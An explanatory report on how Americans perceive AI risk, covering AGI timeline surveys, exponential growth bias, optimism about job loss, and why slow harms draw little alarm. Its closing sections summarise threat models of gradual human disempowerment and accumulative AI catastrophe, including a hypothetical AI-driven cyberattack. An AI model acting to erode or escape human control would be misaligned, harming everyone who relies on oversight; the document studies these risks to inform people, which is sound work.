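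The two-year figure for AGI is hard to interpret. If AGI means AI that matches people at most mental work, it can't arrive three years before human-level AI, so many respondents must have had something weaker in mind. The five-year figure for human-level AI is a better guide to what they expected, and it still implies that the typical American did not see advanced AI as remote.

### What Americans expected in 2026

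Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared American adults with employees of Anthropic, where the survey originated. Both groups answered largely the same questions in August 2026. Among the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. The question was about what AI could do as well as a skilled expert, regardless of whether anyone would use it, according to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*.

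People expected much less change in their own jobs. Only 5% of American workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with over half of Anthropic's staff. The average worker expected it to be able to do 28%. Someone can consistently expect very capable AI within four years but little change at work, since an AI that could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry still couldn't fit a boiler.

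People who use AI tend to expect more from it. In a survey Anthropic launched in April for its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), over 35% of respondents predicted that AI would be able to do most of their work within a year. They were AI users, so their answers are weak evidence of what the general public expects.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer from the public was 2037. That is much later than the date AIMS respondents gave for superintelligence, even though these software tasks are far easier to achieve.

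### How the question changes the date

Some of this disagreement comes from definitions. Respondents must decide for themselves what counts as "human-level AI", and someone impressed by a chatbot may decide that it nearly qualifies already. A question about eight-hour software tasks sets a fixed standard, but most people have nothing familiar to judge it by.

The answer format also affects people's forecasts. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults in May 2024 when AI would have subjective experience, such as the ability to feel pleasure or pain. Some people gave the probability that this would happen by a certain date, while others gave the date by which it would reach a certain probability. Subjective experience is a different milestone from AGI, but the problems with the answers would apply to either.

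Among people who gave probabilities, the median estimate was a 60% chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2100. Those who gave dates thought the chance would reach 90% by 2075. No one could consistently hold both views, because the chance that something will have happened by a given date can't be lower for a later date. One likely reason for the mismatch is that people who gave dates could not answer "never", although the median member of the public thought there was a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. However, when Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, the two formats did not produce significantly different median dates.

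The mean can mislead even more. The median date for a 50% chance was 2050, but the mean was 2179 because some people gave dates centuries away. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median respondent expected sentient AI in five years. Two national surveys about a year apart therefore produced medians of roughly 2028 and 2050 for similar ideas, and public opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in that time.

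| Survey | What people forecast | Public's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2017 | AI with the intelligence of an average person | 44% chance by 2027 |
| *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 2023 | Human-level AI | In five years |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | AI with subjective experience | 50% chance by 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 50% chance by 2037 |
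| Sacher and colleagues, August 2026 | Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% expect it |

Many people also have no forecast to give. In the Anthropic survey, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis excluded them. Including them would lower the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 from 39% to between 31% and 34%. The staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option, so the comparison between the groups is slightly uneven. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that around a fifth of people also choose "not sure" on some of Pew's AI questions. If a survey requires these people to name a year, their answers will be guesses.

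### Do experts expect it later?

Experts gave much later dates for AGI than the public did, but they were asked about a more demanding version of it. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 2047. For both groups, AGI meant AI that could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

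The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of that, or 40%, and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The experts predicted when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI first exists. Forecasts about other people's opinions are easy to misread. The institute had already revised *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier report on the same panel, after readers objected to how it handled a question of this kind.

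When all groups forecast the same milestone, the public expected it to happen latest. The table shows when each group expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks, and how many in each group thought AI would affect the United States positively over the next 20 years.

| Group | Median date for eight-hour tasks | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% |
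| Experts | 2030 | 57.5% |
| Public | 2037 | 42.0% |

Experts' dates for advanced AI are not a reliable standard for judging the public's. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and that nearly all the forecasts predicted far slower progress than AI companies' leaders have warned of.

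### Exponential growth bias

People may expect advanced AI later than it will arrive because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast a steadily doubling quantity grows. Trippenbach and colleagues blamed this bias for part of the public's indifference to AI risk.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, and the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, and reach about 2,700 hours after two years. Someone who expected linear growth would see that the figure had risen from about 3 hours to 27 over the previous year, and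 would predict about 51 hours after one year and 76 after two.

The doubling may not continue. Someone who predicts 51 hours because they expect chips or electricity to run short isn't making this mistake.

In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) demonstrated the bias by asking people to continue rapidly growing series of numbers. Often two-thirds of participants gave answers less than a tenth of the correct value. Errors were worse when growth was faster, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities helped.

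A later study, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020), had more success in correcting the bias. It surveyed Americans in March 2020, as the virus spread, and found that many thought of its growth as linear. Participants who were told to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and supported social distancing more. A similar lesson might increase concern about AI, but the pandemic was already closing schools and filling hospitals, so people could see why more infections mattered. It is less obvious why AI completing longer software tasks would be dangerous.

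The bias also can't fully explain the public's late date for eight-hour tasks. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey, the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time took 1.5 hours. The median member of the public expected 3 hours by the end of 2026. Adding 1.5 hours every eight months or so would give 8 hours in 2029, long before 2037. Even a person who thinks in straight lines should therefore have given an earlier date, unless they expected progress to slow down. (The two medians may come from different people, so this comparison is rough.)

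Progress was faster than any group had predicted. By 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. If this stricter measure had then doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's main measure has, it would have passed 8 hours in about October 2026.

### Do people with short timelines worry more?

No survey of the public seems to have reported a correlation between when people expect AGI and how much they worry about an AI catastrophe. The closest evidence is from Sacher and colleagues, who found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. This relationship was very similar among American workers and Anthropic staff, so the two groups seemed to agree on what more capable AI would mean for employment, even though the staff expected far more from AI.

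People can expect unemployment without worrying about it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) measured concern directly, among users of its AI model, Claude. Those in occupations more exposed to AI worried more about losing work to it, as did those whose work it had sped up most. However, current exposure to AI only roughly indicates how soon someone expects advanced AI, and fear of losing work is a poor proxy for fear of extinction.

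Comparing whole groups suggests the opposite. The superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks earliest and were the most positive about AI, while the public expected them latest and was the least positive. But the groups also differ in education, income and knowledge of AI, so the comparison doesn't show that short timelines make people less worried. Within the public, those who expect these tasks earliest might still be the most worried.

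In the AIMS surveys, 63% of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These policy results also don't show whether people who expect such AI soon are more likely to oppose it.

### What could cause a link?

If a survey found that people who expect AGI by 2030 worry more about catastrophe than those who expect it in 2060, the earlier date might be the cause. For example, a parent who starts to expect AGI in 2030 may realise that their daughter will still be at school. If it is the cause, giving people an earlier date should worry them more, but in Menon and Zhang's job-loss experiment it generally didn't.

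Worry could also make AGI seem closer. Someone frightened by the Hugging Face hack may read every new product launch as a sign that machines are about to take over. Researchers could easily test this by showing people a frightening message that mentions no dates and checking whether they then expect AGI sooner.

Alternatively, following AI news closely could make people both expect advanced AI sooner and worry about it more, because they hear about rapid progress and about the dangers. If so, the link should shrink when researchers compare people who follow AI news equally closely.

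Enthusiasm about AI could hide a real link between expecting it soon and worrying about it. People who look forward to AI curing diseases may expect it soon because they want it soon, and their short timelines would go with less worry. If a survey mixed them with frightened people who also had short timelines, the correlation could be near zero even though timing mattered a great deal to the frightened people.

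Surveying the same people repeatedly would help separate these possibilities by showing whether timelines or worry changed first. The Forecasting Research Institute already does this with its panel, but the public members have hardly changed their minds, so researchers have few changes in opinion to trace. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the importance they expected AI to have in 2040 rose by only 0.07 points on a ten-level scale, compared with 0.39 for superforecasters.

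### Can people expect AGI soon and still rank it low?

Many people who expect advanced AI soon evidently still rank other issues higher. About a third of American adults expected AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, with "don't know" answers kept in the total. In the July Puck poll, only 4% of likely voters put AI among their top two issues. Even if all of them were among the third who expected such AI by 2030, about seven in eight of that group would still have left AI out of their top two. The two surveys sampled different people, so the exact fraction is uncertain, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

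Expectations also rose in September without a matching rise in priority. The polling firm Morning Consult repeated the Anthropic survey's questions from 17 to 24 September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had grown from 39% to 44%, but Gallup's category for technology still drew only 1% that month.

The belief that advanced AI is far off can't be the main reason this large minority ranks AI low among its concerns. It could still matter for other people, such as those who don't expect AI to manage a day's programming before 2037. The surveys don't show that most Americans now expect AGI within a decade, because the AIMS answers are three years old and the newer questions cover narrower abilities.

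However, someone can expect AGI soon and still see catastrophe as distant. They might think that AGI will arrive in 2030 but could threaten humanity only once it runs armies and power stations, perhaps in 2060. They might then worry less about the catastrophe because they discount the future. Surveys of when people expect AGI don't measure how far away they think a catastrophe is.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked how important AI would be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's scale for technologies. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 and expected it to reach 8.06. The public expected 7.25, which is closer to credit cards than to electricity. People who expect so little from AI in 2040 have no obvious reason to be alarmed by a forecast that AGI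 will arrive in 2030.

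## Do people think AI will harm others but not themselves?

Someone can expect powerful AI within a few years and still assume it will harm only other people. Surveys find that workers see AI as a bigger threat to jobs in general than to their own job, though many of them may be right. Extinction, however, would kill everyone, so nobody can consistently expect to be spared.

### Unrealistic optimism

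Unrealistic optimism means judging one's own risk to be lower than that of comparable people when the facts do not support this judgment. The best-known evidence comes from psychologist Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), in which 258 college students compared their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as lung cancer.

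Hundreds of later studies used the same approach. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical example, in which students rate how likely they are to contract heart disease compared with the average student of their age and sex, from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Any one student may have a below-average risk, perhaps because of family history. But the risks of all students must average out to the average risk, so accurate answers should apparently average zero. For bad events, students' actual answers usually average below zero.

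Weinstein suggested several causes. People who thought their own actions could control an event were more convinced that their risk was below average, and *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, a meta-analysis of 27 samples, later confirmed this link. People may also have a stereotype of the victim. Weinstein explained in 1982 that someone who doesn't resemble their own picture of a heart attack patient may feel safe, even if the differences have nothing to do with heart disease. A third possible cause is lack of experience, since people find it hard to imagine having a problem they have never encountered.

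All three could apply to AI. A lawyer might believe she can protect her job by learning new tools, picture the typical victim as a call-centre worker, and know nobody who has lost a job to software.

### The statistical objection

Harris and Hahn (2011) reused Weinstein's title, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, for a critique showing that a group can look optimistic even when nobody in it makes a mistake. Suppose 90 people face a 1% risk of some disease and 10 people face a 41% risk. The average risk is 5%, so the 90 can truthfully say they are below average. If they answer −1 and the other ten answer +3, the highest answer on the scale, the group's average is −0.6, which a researcher would read as optimism. The ten would have to answer +9 to bring the average up to zero.

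A longer scale would not remove the problem entirely. Small samples are more likely to include too few of the rare high-risk people than too many. People also tend to overestimate how common rare misfortunes are. If everyone believed that a disease strikes 20% of people when it strikes 5%, fewer of them would have warning signs than a 20% rate would produce, so on average they would put their own risk below 20%. This would look like optimism, even if their estimates were well above 5%.

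If the objection is right, people should think they are less likely than average to experience any rare event, even a pleasant one. Harris and colleagues tested this by having 102 students rate their chances of experiencing 40 events, compared with the average, on a scale from −5 to +5. As in earlier studies, the students thought they were less likely than average to experience the bad events (−0.32). But they thought the same about the good events (−0.46). Most of these were fairly rare, such as winning national recognition in their profession. An event's perceived frequency explained 58% of the variation in ratings between events, and its desirability explained nothing further.

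### Replies and better designs

Weinstein and three colleagues replied in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013) that the criticisms apply mainly to group averages on comparative questions, and are less damaging than they seem even there. Researchers can avoid the problem by checking each person's estimate against that person's own risk or later outcome. Harris and colleagues accept the distinction but point out that most optimism research uses comparative questions.

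Another solution is to change the comparison. In *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, Kruger and Burrus had about 50 students compare themselves with the median student, the one in the exact middle of the group. In the disease example, the median person has a 1% risk, so the 90 low-risk people would be wrong to say that theirs was lower. The students still thought they were less likely than the median student to experience rare events and more likely to experience common ones. This is a real error, but the students made it for good and bad events alike, so wishful thinking can't be the main cause. Kruger and Burrus conclude that people think about their own chances and give too little thought to everyone else's.

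They also found some sign of wishful thinking. When students in an earlier experiment rated their own risk and the average person's separately, they rated their own lower for both rare and common misfortunes, but by less than one point on a seven-point scale.

Harris and colleagues ran four further experiments in which participants had no private knowledge that could justify rating their own risk differently from someone else's. In two of them, either the participant or someone else would lose £5 if a red counter was drawn in a game. Participants did not think the loss was less likely when their own money was at stake, and in the final experiment they thought it was more likely. However, losing £5 is trivial compared with losing a career, and a game of chance gives people no reason to think their own skill will protect them.

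### Fear for one's own job

The gap between personal and general risk from AI is clearest in employment. In August 2026, 27% of American workers told Gallup they worried that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). The share had stayed between 13% and 17% from 2017 to 2021 and reached 22% in 2023 (Gallup, *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*). Gallup interviewed only 507 workers in August, so the true rise over the past year could have been as small as one or two points.

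Far more people expect AI to reduce employment overall. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% of adults thought it would cut the number of American jobs over the next ten years. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next twenty.

These answers are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine in ten workers who thought their own job was safe. The questions also differ, since the 79% is a prediction by adults in general about AI, while the 27% is a worry among workers about any technology.

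The gap remains when the same people answer both questions. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, surveyed over 1,500 workers for *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*. About 24% saw AI as a direct threat to their own career, and 42% saw it as a threat to the availability or quality of jobs more broadly. A survey by the Philadelphia Fed, part of the US central bank, also found that people were more likely to agree that AI was affecting the job market than that it was affecting their own work. But even these surveys don't show that people are biased, because AI can threaten many jobs but not all of them.

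A fairer test would ask workers to estimate both their own chance of losing their job and the average worker's. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) measured the first in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. On average, American workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. Yet 53% of workers who did not use AI at work, and 40% of those who did, put their own chance below 5%. These estimates are lopsided in the same way as the disease example. Roughly half of workers placed themselves far below the average, and they could all be right if AI threatens some occupations much more than others.

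### Do workers judge their own exposure correctly?

Hartley and colleagues compared workers' fears of losing their jobs with how exposed their occupations are to language models, scored by the tasks each occupation involves. Workers in more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job at 21% on average, and those in less exposed ones put it at 16%. Fear therefore rises with exposure, but only slightly. Exposure is only a rough guide to the risk of losing a job, because a tool that does part of someone's work may make them more productive instead of redundant.

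Workers may even be too pessimistic. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations, although some other researchers have found losses among young and entry-level workers. It is too early to check the workers' forecasts, because they cover two years and the survey only began asking all workers, including those who did not use AI, in March 2026. Still, an average estimate of 20% is hard to reconcile with the idea that workers as a group feel invulnerable.

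*Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment* (Barrera Jimenez, Arroyo Barriguete and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 201 people to examine whether workers expected AI to affect other people's jobs more than their own. This tendency was strongest in healthcare, law and public administration, and weaker in technology and among people who knew more about AI. A nurse who washes and lifts patients may have good reason to feel safer than most, but that view is harder to defend for a lawyer who spends the day reading and drafting documents, which language models can do.

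The Phoenix Center, a policy research organisation, argues that the size of the gap between perceived risk to others and to oneself cannot reveal its cause, but that the way it changes with experience might. If seeing AI at work makes the risk to themselves feel more real to people, the gap should shrink. If people use the technology's limits to reassure themselves, it should widen. If the gap reflects a fixed disposition, experience should make no difference. The smaller gap among knowledgeable workers fits the first explanation, but people who know a lot about AI often work in technology, where their jobs may really be at greater risk.

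A Polish survey offers stronger evidence that this is a general habit. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* describes research at SWPS University in which a representative sample rated the risks of AI for increasingly distant groups. Respondents rated the risk lowest for "you and your close ones", higher for someone in the same city, higher still for a fellow citizen, and highest for "a person in the world". Age, education and professional status made little difference to the pattern. If people were reasoning from their own circumstances, those in different jobs, such as clerks and bricklayers, should have answered differently.

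However, the groups in the Polish survey became larger as well as more distant. In *A group size effect on personal risk judgments*, students read about the heart attack risks of employees at fictional companies and judged the typical employee to be at greater risk when the company was larger. The experiments had only 32 and 18 students, but they suggest that distance may not be the only reason a person somewhere in the world seems more vulnerable than a neighbour.

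### Deception, loss of skill and dependence

People may also think that AI will fool others or dull their minds, but that they themselves will be unaffected. *Other People's Problems*, presented at a conference in August 2026, describes surveys that asked music professionals about their jobs and undergraduates about their academic skills. The researchers expected each group to see colleagues or classmates as more at risk than themselves. Early results supported this, but data collection was still under way.

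Many young Americans say AI harms them personally. Pew Research Center reports that adults under 30 are the age group most likely to think AI will be bad for both society and themselves. Most of them use chatbots, and they are as likely to say these tools hurt their own creativity as help it. Few seem to think they are immune, though they may still believe other people's creativity suffers more.

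Whether people think AI could deceive them may depend on what they believe about their friends. Participants in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) thought that people they knew well were much less likely than Americans in general to write messages with a chatbot. The paper suggests that they may have believed this because it was comforting. Someone who assumes that every message from a friend is the friend's own work could be easier to mislead. But some people's friends do use chatbots less than average, so finding out whether a participant was wrong would require asking their friends.

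Deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) would allow a cleaner test than jobs do. Researchers could ask people to predict how many fakes they will spot in a set of clips, then count how many they spot. To test for loss of skill, researchers could ask students to predict how well they will write an essay without a chatbot, then have them write one. Both designs compare each person's prediction with their own result, which avoids Harris and Hahn's objection.

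### Why extinction leaves no room for a gap

If AI killed every human, survey respondents who were still alive would die too. A careful driver can reasonably expect fewer accidents than average, but care, skill and a safe occupation do not protect anyone from extinction. Two people of the same age and health therefore face the same risk of dying from it.

Age is a partial exception. A 75-year-old who expects extinction in 2070 can truthfully say that it will kill other people but not her. But her reason would be distance in time, and a 20-year-old with the same forecast could not say this.

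Because extinction would kill everyone, it would be an unusually good test of unrealistic optimism. As Harris and colleagues note, their statistical objection applies only if people know something that distinguishes their own risk from the average. Nobody knows anything like that about extinction, so if researchers asked people to compare their risk with that of someone of the same age and health, everyone should answer zero, meaning no difference. An average clearly below zero would mean people had either misunderstood the question or felt protected for no good reason.

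This reasoning doesn't apply to every AI catastrophe. If humans survived but permanently lost control, some might live much better than others. A wealthy person, or a farmer who grows her own food, might be right to expect to cope better than most.

### What could invulnerability to extinction mean?

A person who feels safe from extinction might doubt that it will happen, trust that someone will prevent it, or expect to survive. The table shows how three imaginary people could each reach a personal risk of 4% by multiplying different estimates.

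| Reason for feeling safe | Chance that an AI system tries to kill everyone | Chance that nobody stops it | Chance of dying if nobody stops it | Personal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the event | 4% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Trusts someone to prevent it | 40% | 10% | 100% | 4% |
| Expects to survive | 40% | 100% | 10% | 4% |

People who doubt the risk may have considered it and judged it low, but people can also hear a warning without accepting it. UC Merced reported that in Menon and Zhang's experiment, forecasts that transformative AI would arrive sooner did not meaningfully change people's estimates of when job losses would occur.

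People could also reasonably trust others to prevent an AI catastrophe, but few Americans seem to trust companies to do so. Only 27% told Gallup they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Americans might still count on governments, or on engineers to switch off a dangerous system in time.

People can believe that AI will harm others but not themselves only if they expect to survive, and by definition no one survives extinction. They may be picturing a disaster with survivors, in which the victims live in big cities while they have a cabin in the woods. Weinstein's ideas about control and stereotypes would fit this picture well.

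The polls on extinction can't show how common any of these beliefs are, because pollsters asked about humanity as a whole. They could find out by adding three questions, one for each column of estimates in the table. The answers would help campaigners, because someone who expects to survive needs to hear what extinction means, while someone who trusts engineers to prevent it needs evidence about whether they can.

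A sense of invulnerability seems least able to explain the voters who tell pollsters that extinction is likely but don't prioritise AI. If they meant what they said, they believe the danger is real and have presumably already allowed for the chance that someone will prevent it. They could feel safe only if they expected to survive an extinction or to die before it happens.

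## Why do slow harms cause so little alarm?

Slow-onset harm from AI could do great damage in steps too small to frighten anyone. Psychological distance doesn't easily explain why such harm causes little alarm, because the harm has often already begun close to home.

Michael Glantz, who studied how societies respond to environmental change, called slow harms "creeping environmental problems". He applied the idea to the Aral Sea in Central Asia, which shrank over decades as irrigation took water from the rivers that fed it. Glantz observed that societies react fairly quickly to sudden changes but have much more trouble noticing slow ones.

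In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described one reason slow harms cause little alarm, which he called shifting baselines. Each generation treats the world it first knew as normal and measures later changes against it. A biologist who starts work when cod are already scarce will notice any further decline but may overlook how many there were a century earlier.

Writers often compare people facing slow harms to a frog that stays in water as it gradually heats to a boil, although Grist notes that real frogs jump out.

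### How a harm can grow without alarming anyone

Some changes are too small to notice. Olson and Rejeski (2018), in *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy*, contrast oil spills, which demand an immediate response, with "slow threats" that add up over time. In an earlier report, Olson noted that the world had warmed by an average of 0.13°C per decade over the previous 50 years. That is about a hundredth of a degree a year, which is too little for anyone to feel.

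People also tend to judge the present against the recent past. Suppose a bank replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot, and the wait to reach a person grows by a minute every year. A customer who waits ten minutes may remember last year's nine and feel only mildly annoyed, even if the wait was once one minute.

A slow harm rarely gives journalists an event to report. The outbreak of war with Iran soon changed Americans' answers to Gallup's open question, but editors have no reason to cover a harm today instead of next month if it grows by the same amount every day. Problems that take decades to develop also typically get low priority in the US government, where political appointees stay for two years on average, according to the Environmental Law Institute.

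It can also be hard to know whom to blame for slow harms. The Union of International Associations, in its encyclopedia of world problems, describes "slow violence" as harm that often has no clear perpetrator and happens too slowly for people to assign blame. Even people who notice a loss may not connect it to its cause. In Princeton, New Jersey, residents told the researcher Grace Liu that they could skate on the local lake less often than before, but they didn't necessarily link this to climate change.

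The benefits of a technology may come before its harms. A hospital that buys software to read scans gets faster results in the first week. If its radiologists gradually lose the ability to read scans unaided, the hospital may not find out until the software fails years later. By then, retraining them could cost far more than keeping up their skills would have.

### How quickly strange weather becomes normal

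Studying reactions to the weather is an unusually direct way to measure how quickly people's sense of normal changes. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the weekly posts mentioning the weather in each county, and took a high count as a sign that people found the weather remarkable.

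The researchers compared each week's temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same place and time of year. Some counties had warmed or cooled much more than others since then, so the researchers could test whether people who had already lived through several unusual years reacted differently from people who had not.

In cold conditions, a week 3°C colder than the 1980s average initially drew extra comment, but after more than five years of such weeks, it no longer did. Comment on unusually hot, humid weather faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People seem to judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier.

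People might have stopped commenting on the weather because they had adapted to it, perhaps by buying better coats or installing air conditioning. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure. People seem to have stopped finding the weather worth mentioning even though it still worsened their mood.

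People can talk less about the weather without worrying less about the climate. Moore and colleagues found some initial evidence that belief in climate change follows this recent baseline, but they say the link needs more research. They studied only average temperatures, and suggest that people may not get used to floods, storms and wildfires so easily. By the same logic, sudden incidents such as the Hugging Face hack may cause more alarm than a gradual loss of control.

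### Why a growing harm can feel constant

Suppose a harm grows by one unit a year, and people compare its current level with the average from two to eight years ago. Once the harm has lasted eight years, that average is always five units below the current level, so people feel the same five-unit change even as the total harm keeps growing.

| Years since the harm began | Total harm | What people treat as normal | Felt change |
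|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 |

In the tenth year people overlook half of the harm, and in the fiftieth they overlook 90%. If they react to the change they notice, they will be no more alarmed in the fiftieth year than in the tenth.

Moore and colleagues applied their estimates to climate projections that assume high emissions throughout this century. In those projections, the United States becomes far hotter than it was from 1981 to 2010. But temperatures stay only slightly above the shifting baseline that people treat as normal, and 26% of years seem cooler than normal because natural variation hides the trend.

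This result depends on fairly steady growth. If a harm doubled every five years and people compared it with its level five years earlier, the change they felt would always be half the total, such as 8 units when the total was 16 and 16 when it was 32. AI's abilities have recently grown much faster than that, so a drifting baseline should not stop people from noticing them. The resulting harms could still grow slowly, since companies, courts and schools may take years to hand work over to AI.

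### Turning a trend into a yes or no

If people miss a trend because each step is small, it might help to show them whether an event happened each year. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025) tested this in experiments with 799 people. Some participants saw a chart of gradually rising winter temperatures in a fictional town. Others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated both datasets so that the trends were equally strong.

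People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more than those who saw the temperatures did (d = 0.40, 95% CI 0.26 to 0.54). By that estimate, the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about 66% of the temperature group. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' summary, reports that the lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, even though their chart showed only whether the lake had frozen.

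The effect persisted when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures, and when they used real records from towns in the United States and Europe. In follow-up experiments, the 398 participants were more likely to see a sudden shift in the yes-or-no record and agreed more about when it had happened. Liu and colleagues call this an illusion because the underlying change was gradual.

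The illusion may not be the only cause. A frozen lake may also remind people of skating, and a yes-or-no chart takes less effort to read. Showing people a yes-or-no record of something they don't care about would help separate these explanations.

The experiments measured how large the effects of climate change seemed, but did not test whether people acted on them. Jennifer Marlon, a climate communication researcher at Yale, told Grist that such charts also tend to lose detail. Still, the approach could suit some of AI's slow harms. A yes-or-no record might show whether a law firm hired any trainees each year, or whether a hospital's staff could work for a day without their software.

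### Could people lose control gradually?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control without any AI system seizing power. They reason that governments and economies serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century.

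If AI did most of the work, institutions would need people much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits might have little reason to listen to voters, even if it still held elections.

Competition would push institutions to hand decisions to AI. A company whose staff review every decision would be slower and more expensive than a rival that lets AI decide. A country that kept AI out of its armed forces might fall behind its enemies. People could lose control without any company or country wanting that to happen.

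Fixing one part of the problem would not necessarily help overall. If the state paid an income to people who lost their jobs, they could still buy food, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing profits to influence politicians and public opinion.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain wealthy but have little say over what happens. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot meet their basic needs. Either would be an AI catastrophe if people could never regain control.

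This process could look like progress for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. A worker who compared her pay with five years earlier would see an improvement until quite late. She would also have nobody obvious to blame, since each AI system might be doing what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* likewise describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent or defining event behind it.

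To make the process visible, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the fraction of the most popular content that people create. These measures would need to be compared with a fixed starting point. If labour's share fell by one percentage point a year, someone looking back five years would see a drop of five points whether the share had reached 50% or 20%.

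### Small failures that add up to a collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow route to disaster, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes a catastrophe.

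Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, and governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

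In this story, the catastrophe arrives with an event that would alarm everyone, but by then society is too fragile to recover. People who judged the earlier problems separately might have thought each one manageable.

One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic shows that a local crisis can spread worldwide, but it is weaker evidence that a global collapse would be permanent, since economies recovered. A long blackout would also shut down many AI systems, which might give people a chance to rebuild without them.

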